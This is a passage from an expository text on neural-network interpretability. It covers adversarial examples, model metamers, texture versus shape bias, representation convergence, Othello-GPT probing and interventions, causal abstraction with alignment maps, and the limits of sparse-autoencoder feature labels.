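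Not every adversarial example fits this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which no network could learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Despite these objections, the accuracies in the table are strong evidence for the narrower claim that classifiers can use non-robust features.

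### Different images with the same activity

An adversarial example changes a network's answer but not a person's. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for the reverse, images that a network treats as equivalent but people do not. They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a photograph, then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. The activity at all later layers then matches too, as does the network's answer. The researchers call the resulting image a model metamer, after metamers, colours that differ physically but look identical.

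If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognise an object, people would recognise the object in a metamer. In the experiments, groups of about 20 people sorted images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones. This happened with all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets, and with networks trained without labels. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise.

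A feature can therefore match "bird" on every photograph in a test set and also be active for noise. How much this matters depends on whether the network receives anything other than photographs. The search for metamers may also favour some over others. Even a good result would prove little, because a network that only copied its input would pass the test.

The mismatch was mostly specific to each network. Other networks generally also failed to recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers, and they tended to succeed on the same metamers as people did. Networks do share non-robust features, however. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural images, and in a large set of these networks, the more robust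 ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

### Texture or shape

A more familiar difference between people and networks concerns cues that people can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 such images to people and to four networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard measure, which ignores all answers that name neither object:

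shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The training data allowed networks to rely on texture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then removed texture as a useful clue by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The patch network reached only 10.0% on the repainted images, but a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose to 81%. Changing the data was enough to make the same architecture rely on shape, as people do. However, Feather and colleagues found that the same kind of training made metamers no more recognisable, so it did not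 bring the network closer to people in every respect.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hybrid images made the comparison between networks and people unfair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often contained pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The researchers instead weakened one cue at a time and measured what share of the accuracy on the original images remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces and keeping the edges.

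| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Comparing columns is less reliable than it looks, because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and networks within a column is more reliable. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network still depended more on texture than people did.

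The two papers also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a field of many small bottles counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises objects by small pieces and relies less than people do on how the pieces fit together.

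How much a network relies on these cues also depends on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Relying on texture can still match human concepts, since people also recognise a field or a residential area partly by its texture.

### Whether better networks are closer to people

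In the table above, modern training narrowed the gap, and CLIP nearly closed it. Size does not explain the differences between the networks, because EfficientNet has more parameters than the ResNet-50 but kept only 24.0% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also found more units for whole animals and fewer for animal parts in ResNet50v2 than in ResNet50.

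Other measures do not show this progress. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to understand, and the newest networks seemed to do worse than older ones. A network can therefore respond to distorted images more like a person does while its individual units become harder to understand.

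Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that larger and better models converge on one representation of the world's statistical structure, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. It resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but rests on measurements. A common measurement finds each image's nearest neighbours in two networks, meaning the images that produce the most similar activity, and calculates the fraction that the networks share. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its score is 0.3. Among 1,000 images, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

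Chance agreement is much higher for some other measures, and it grows with the size of the networks. For example, a linear map can usually turn a network's activity on the test images into any other set of numbers, even random ones, if the network has at least as many units as there are images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by comparing the actual score with scores obtained after shuffling one network's activity across images, which destroys any real correspondence. After this correction, the convergence in the overall arrangement of images largely disappeared. Networks were still similar in which images they placed near each other, even across different types of data, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

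*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that better-performing networks are more similar only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between measures is hard to interpret, because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge in which inputs they place close together.

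### Similar judgements from different features

Convergence between networks would not by itself make them more similar to people. Researchers can compare networks with people using an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. For a network, they find the two images that produce the most similar activity and treat the third as the odd one out. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network's agreement with the structure of human concepts depends more on what it learns from than on its size.

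Agreement in such judgements does not imply shared features. The rotation in Network Dissection makes this precise. A rotation preserves every distance between two images:

|Qf(x) − Qf(x′)| = |f(x) − f(x′)|

The rotated layer therefore has the same nearest neighbours as the original and gives the same result in every odd-one-out trial, yet its units match 80% fewer concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes this difference to the methods' assumptions. Methods that compare representations usually ignore rotations, shifts and changes of scale, whereas many methods that extract concepts assume that only a few are active at a time, which favours some directions over others.

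Two networks can place the same images close together for different reasons, so similar judgements need not indicate similar directions, even after allowing for a rotation. One network may group elephants by their outline and the other by their skin. Both would give the same neighbours on ordinary photographs, and only an image such as the cat with elephant skin would separate them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a feature is active for horses and sometimes for dogs, correlations alone do not settle whether it represents horses, with occasional errors, or "horse or dog". The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how a network uses its representations in a task.

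Measures of similarity to the brain have a comparable limit. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation, after correcting for multiple tests, between how well networks predict activity in four visual areas of the brain and how well people recognise the networks' metamers.

Training a network to reproduce human similarity judgements would raise its agreement with people by design. The training would reward the network for treating a wolf and a dog as similar, whether it relied on their muzzles, the texture of their fur or a pattern that nobody can see. Finding out which of these it used would require changing each one separately and checking whether the network still treated the two animals as similar.

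## Board-game and language models: how the test affects the answer

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It receives only a list of moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out from that list where every disc lies. Researchers who look for the board inside the model therefore know what they should find, and they can use the rules to predict which moves should become legal if one disc changes. Two groups nevertheless reached different conclusions about how the same trained model represents the board, because they trained their probes on different concepts.

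### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the positions of many discs, and a single move can change several of them.

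Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre. The symbols don't indicate which squares are neighbours or who made the move, and the training data contain neither the board nor the rules.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues retrained it without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, although it had seen none of the test games.

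### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from a layer's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of squares. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activity, was wrong for at least 20.4%. On an untrained copy of the model it was wrong for at least 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. But a probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units reduced the error on the trained model to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

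Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe and changed the concept. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy they measured for each probe in any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
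|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. The linear probe also succeeded on a one-layer version of the model.

A short calculation explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m × p = 1. This is a parity of two values, so no weighted sum of m and p can separate black discs from white ones. Two ReLU units can do it, because

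R(m + p) + R(−m − p)

is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. A nonlinear probe can therefore work out the colour from "mine" and the turn, even if the model never combines the two.

The linear probe's poor results fit this account. If the probe identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of each disc, it would be right for 53% of squares plus half of the other 47%, or about 76%. The two groups measured accuracies of 75.0% and 79.6%.

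"Mine" thus has its own direction for each square, which is the second grade of match, while "black" can only be decoded. Both are human concepts that an Othello player would understand, but the model's concept did not have the form that researchers had first looked for. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, they find the model's version sensible, since the rules treat the two players alike. With "mine" and "yours", a single rule for legal moves serves both players.

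They also found parts of the model that could produce this representation. Some attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier moves to later ones, attend only to every second move, so they collect one player's moves. Empty squares are easier to identify because a square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it. After the first layer's attention step, a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

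### Changing the board inside the model

A probe cannot show that the model uses the board, so both groups changed the model's activity and looked at its predictions. Li and colleagues selected a square and adjusted the activity by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe classified the square as holding a different disc. They then compared the legal moves on the new board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted every missing move and every wrong one. In 1,000 test cases the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the new board, so the model could not have memorised what to do there. The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 when the activity was unchanged.

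To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" direction for that square to the activity once per layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

These interventions show that the model uses the contents of the squares, which is the third grade of match. They do not by themselves show whether it uses "black" or "mine", because at any given moment turning a black disc white also turns one player's disc into the other's. The difference appears over several turns, because the "mine" direction for a square keeps its meaning throughout the game, so a direction that makes a disc black when black is to move would make it white one turn later.

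The result also depends on which layers researchers change, and how many. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the fifth layer, but it was back to its old colour in the sixth. The change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to change enough layers before the model's predictions changed to match. A researcher who changed one layer and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the board.

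The model has directions for which discs the latest move has flipped, which neither group had expected. A program that updates the board after every move would need this information, but an eight-layer transformer cannot work through up to 60 moves one at a time. Even so, when Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one square, the model's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc had kept its colour. They averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the change.

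The board does not explain all of the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the model does not always work out the board first. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as the rules require, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several procedures for the same task, or makes a rough prediction in early layers and refines it with the board later.

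The squares that a model's predictions depend on can change with the games it is trained on. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on about 112,000 championship games, by players who were trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, while those of the model trained on random moves depended almost entirely on the squares that make a move legal. The copy also represented the board less accurately, with an error of at least 9.4% for the nonlinear probe, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. It was trained on far fewer games, so the players' strategies may not be the reason for the difference in accuracy.

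The result holds across several architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, and their features for it were very similar.

Chess programs can be tested for concepts of strategy. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, but unlike Othello-GPT it started with the rules and the structure of the board. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could predict human chess concepts from the activity of its layers. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that were absent from human play and taught them to grandmasters, whose performance improved. By Freiesleben's broad definition, a feature without a human counterpart can therefore acquire one after the network has been trained.

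### What the probe learns by itself

Othello-GPT's activity contains the list of moves, and the moves determine the board. A powerful enough probe could therefore calculate the board even if the model had not. Li and colleagues tested this by also training the nonlinear probe on the untrained copy. The probe was wrong for at least 25.4% of squares on that copy, hardly better than the linear probe. Since it was wrong for only 1.7% on the trained model, most of the calculation must take place in the model.

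John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activity whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, researchers assign every word an arbitrary label, such as 3 for "cat" and 1 for "blue", and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Accuracy of 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the arbitrary labels would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech, while 95% and 60% would be much stronger evidence.

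Such controls measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the network, so they strengthen the evidence only for the first two grades of match.

### Exchanging one intermediate step

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps and matches each step to a part of the network. In the main test, called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and replaces one part's activity in the base run with its activity from the source run. If the network carries out the algorithm, its answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same exchange.

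Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm compares the first two objects, then the last two, and then checks whether the results agree.

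They also describe a ReLU network with hand-picked weights for objects x₁ to x₄, each coded as 0 or 1. The four units in its first hidden layer are

R(x₁ − x₂), R(x₂ − x₁), R(x₃ − x₄), R(x₄ − x₃)

The first two are both zero if the first pair matches, and the last two are both zero if the second pair does. Let u be the sum of the first two units and v the sum of the last two. The rest of the network computes

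R(|u − v| − 0.99(u + v))

and an output of zero means "yes". To test whether the last two units carry the second comparison, one can copy them from the source run into the base run.

| | Input | First two units | Last two units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 and 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01, "no" |
| Source | 0, 1 and 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01, "no" |
| Base with the source's last two units | | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, "yes" |

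The algorithm predicts the same change. In the base, the first pair matches and the second does not. Replacing the second comparison's result with the source's makes both comparisons positive, so the answer becomes "yes". Both original answers were "no", so this exchange is more informative than one that merely copies the source's answer.

In trained networks, the steps seldom line up with separate groups of units. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers found the two comparisons in a network trained on this task only after rotating the activity of a layer. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation by gradient descent to maximize the share of interchange interventions that give the answer the algorithm predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

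An alignment map is a reversible way of rewriting a layer's activity, and rotations are one kind. More flexible maps can make a network appear to perform steps that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether two comparisons agree. It stores whether the first pair matches and also the final answer, but never the second comparison alone. The second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. For example, if the first pair matches but the final answer is "no", the second pair does not match. A map can therefore rewrite the stored values as the two comparisons without losing any information. Whether the circuit counts as performing the second comparison depends on which maps one allows.

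### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

A match proves almost nothing if the test allows every reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, such maps can align any network with any algorithm for the network's task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and some activity in each layer must lead to each possible answer. The order of the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task.

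Roughly, the second assumption means that the input can be identified from a layer's activity, so a sufficiently complex map can encode the algorithm's steps for that input, regardless of how the network works. The third means that, after an exchange, the map can produce activity that leads to the required answer.

The researchers then trained such maps. In the task with two pairs, a nonlinear map achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. They also used sentences like "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Anna". Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the name order is ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints available from throughout training.

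An eight-layer nonlinear map had close to 100% accuracy for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, even before training began. The model itself started to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly together with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. The researchers say that this intuitively favours linear representations, but they cannot formally justify the inference.

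One reply is that a good map should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the training sentences, the maps failed. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting and argue that generalisation should have a crucial role in such analyses. Geiger and colleagues also argue for studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. But new examples alone are not enough. The test has to change whatever the map could have memorised, because the maps for untrained models worked on new sentences with familiar names.

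Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store the relevant concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation of an intermediate step. Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence for nonlinear representations, including the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circular representation, but the position on the circle is not a weighted sum of the network's activity.

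### A false rule that passes a linear test

Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They then found a direction in a language model that appeared to implement this rule when they intervened on it.

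The trick works with only two numbers in a layer. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive and singular if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 for each. The activity (g, n) is then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

Along the diagonal direction, g and n change by equal amounts, and a subject's position is g + n, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". An interchange intervention that gives "man" the value of "woman" raises the sum by 2 by adding 1 to both numbers. This changes the activity from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Giving "woman" the value of "man" changes (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Whenever the base and the source differ in gender, the intervention produces the verb that the false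 rule requires. In normal use, gender does not affect the verb in this network. The intervention created the connection by changing n because g differed.

In Pythia-1B, a rotation alone had some of this effect, and a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates had a much stronger effect. The researchers also prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

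The same thing happened with a more plausible step than the rule about gender, carrying the one in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a model represents the carry, then replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers used a rotation and a map of two coordinates to produce such changes in Llama3.1-8B.

They then moved the activity to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. In a comparison case, subject-verb agreement, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its verb form. Removing the plane from the addition model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average.

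The small drop makes the apparent carry much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that Llama3.1-8B never uses this plane, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Anthropic's researchers found no carrying step in Claude 3.5 Haiku either. An intervention with the predicted effect is therefore necessary for the third grade of match but not sufficient. Researchers should also check whether the feature affects the output during normal use, for example by removing it.

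The evidence from Othello is less vulnerable to this objection. Nanda and colleagues trained their directions only to read the board, not to change the predicted moves. When they used the directions for different squares to edit the model's internal representation of the board, the predicted moves were almost always legal on the edited board. An accidental link between an unused signal and a direction that controls the output could occur for one square, but it is unlikely to occur for many.

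### Features without a concept chosen in advance

For all these tests, researchers first have to think of a concept, and "mine" and "yours" show how easily they can choose the wrong version. Sparse autoencoders let them start from the network instead. Such a tool approximates a layer's activity h as a weighted sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

where the directions d₁ to d_m are the same for every input and m is larger than the number of units in the layer. Training adjusts the directions and weights to reduce the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to |a₁| + … + |a_m|. The penalty keeps most of the weights at zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it stands for one thing, unlike a polysemantic unit.

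Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examine Anthropic's results, the best known of this kind. Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Its labeled features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in pictures as well as text. This apparently strong evidence for human concepts in the model depends on how the autoencoder forms its features and how researchers label them.

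The penalty can create features that the network does not use as units. Suppose a network has one direction for French text and another for cooking, at right angles and each of length 1. For a French recipe, both weights are 1 and the penalty is proportional to 2. If the dictionary has room for a third direction halfway between them, the tool can describe the same activity with a single weight of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty is therefore lower with a separate feature for French cooking, even if the network processes the language and the topic independently. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and this choice affects which concepts they find. The training also does nothing to keep features distinct, and Ronge and colleagues found that features on similar themes were difficult to tell apart.

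People cannot label millions of features by hand, so a second language model reads passages on which a feature is active and proposes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the description is scored by how well these predictions correlate with the actual activity. The label therefore reflects when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. Anthropic researchers have advised treating such labels as hypotheses.

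Steering tests a feature's effect on the output. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature for "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activity, Claude's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role, as a working standard. They repeated the main experiments with public sparse autoencoders for Llama3.1-8B. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but success depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

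This replication used a different model and different dictionaries, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's features for Claude have the same weaknesses. It does show that a striking example is not enough to establish a match between a feature and a concept, since a feature can steer the output at one strength or in one context and not in another. Labels raise the same difficulty as the photographs in which only the basketballs are orange. The feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper is labeled "coffee" but is also active on coffins, and because the two words begin with the same four letters, it may respond partly to spelling. Collecting more passages about coffee could never reveal this. A researcher would also have to test passages about espresso, which share only the topic, and passages about coffins, which share only the letters.
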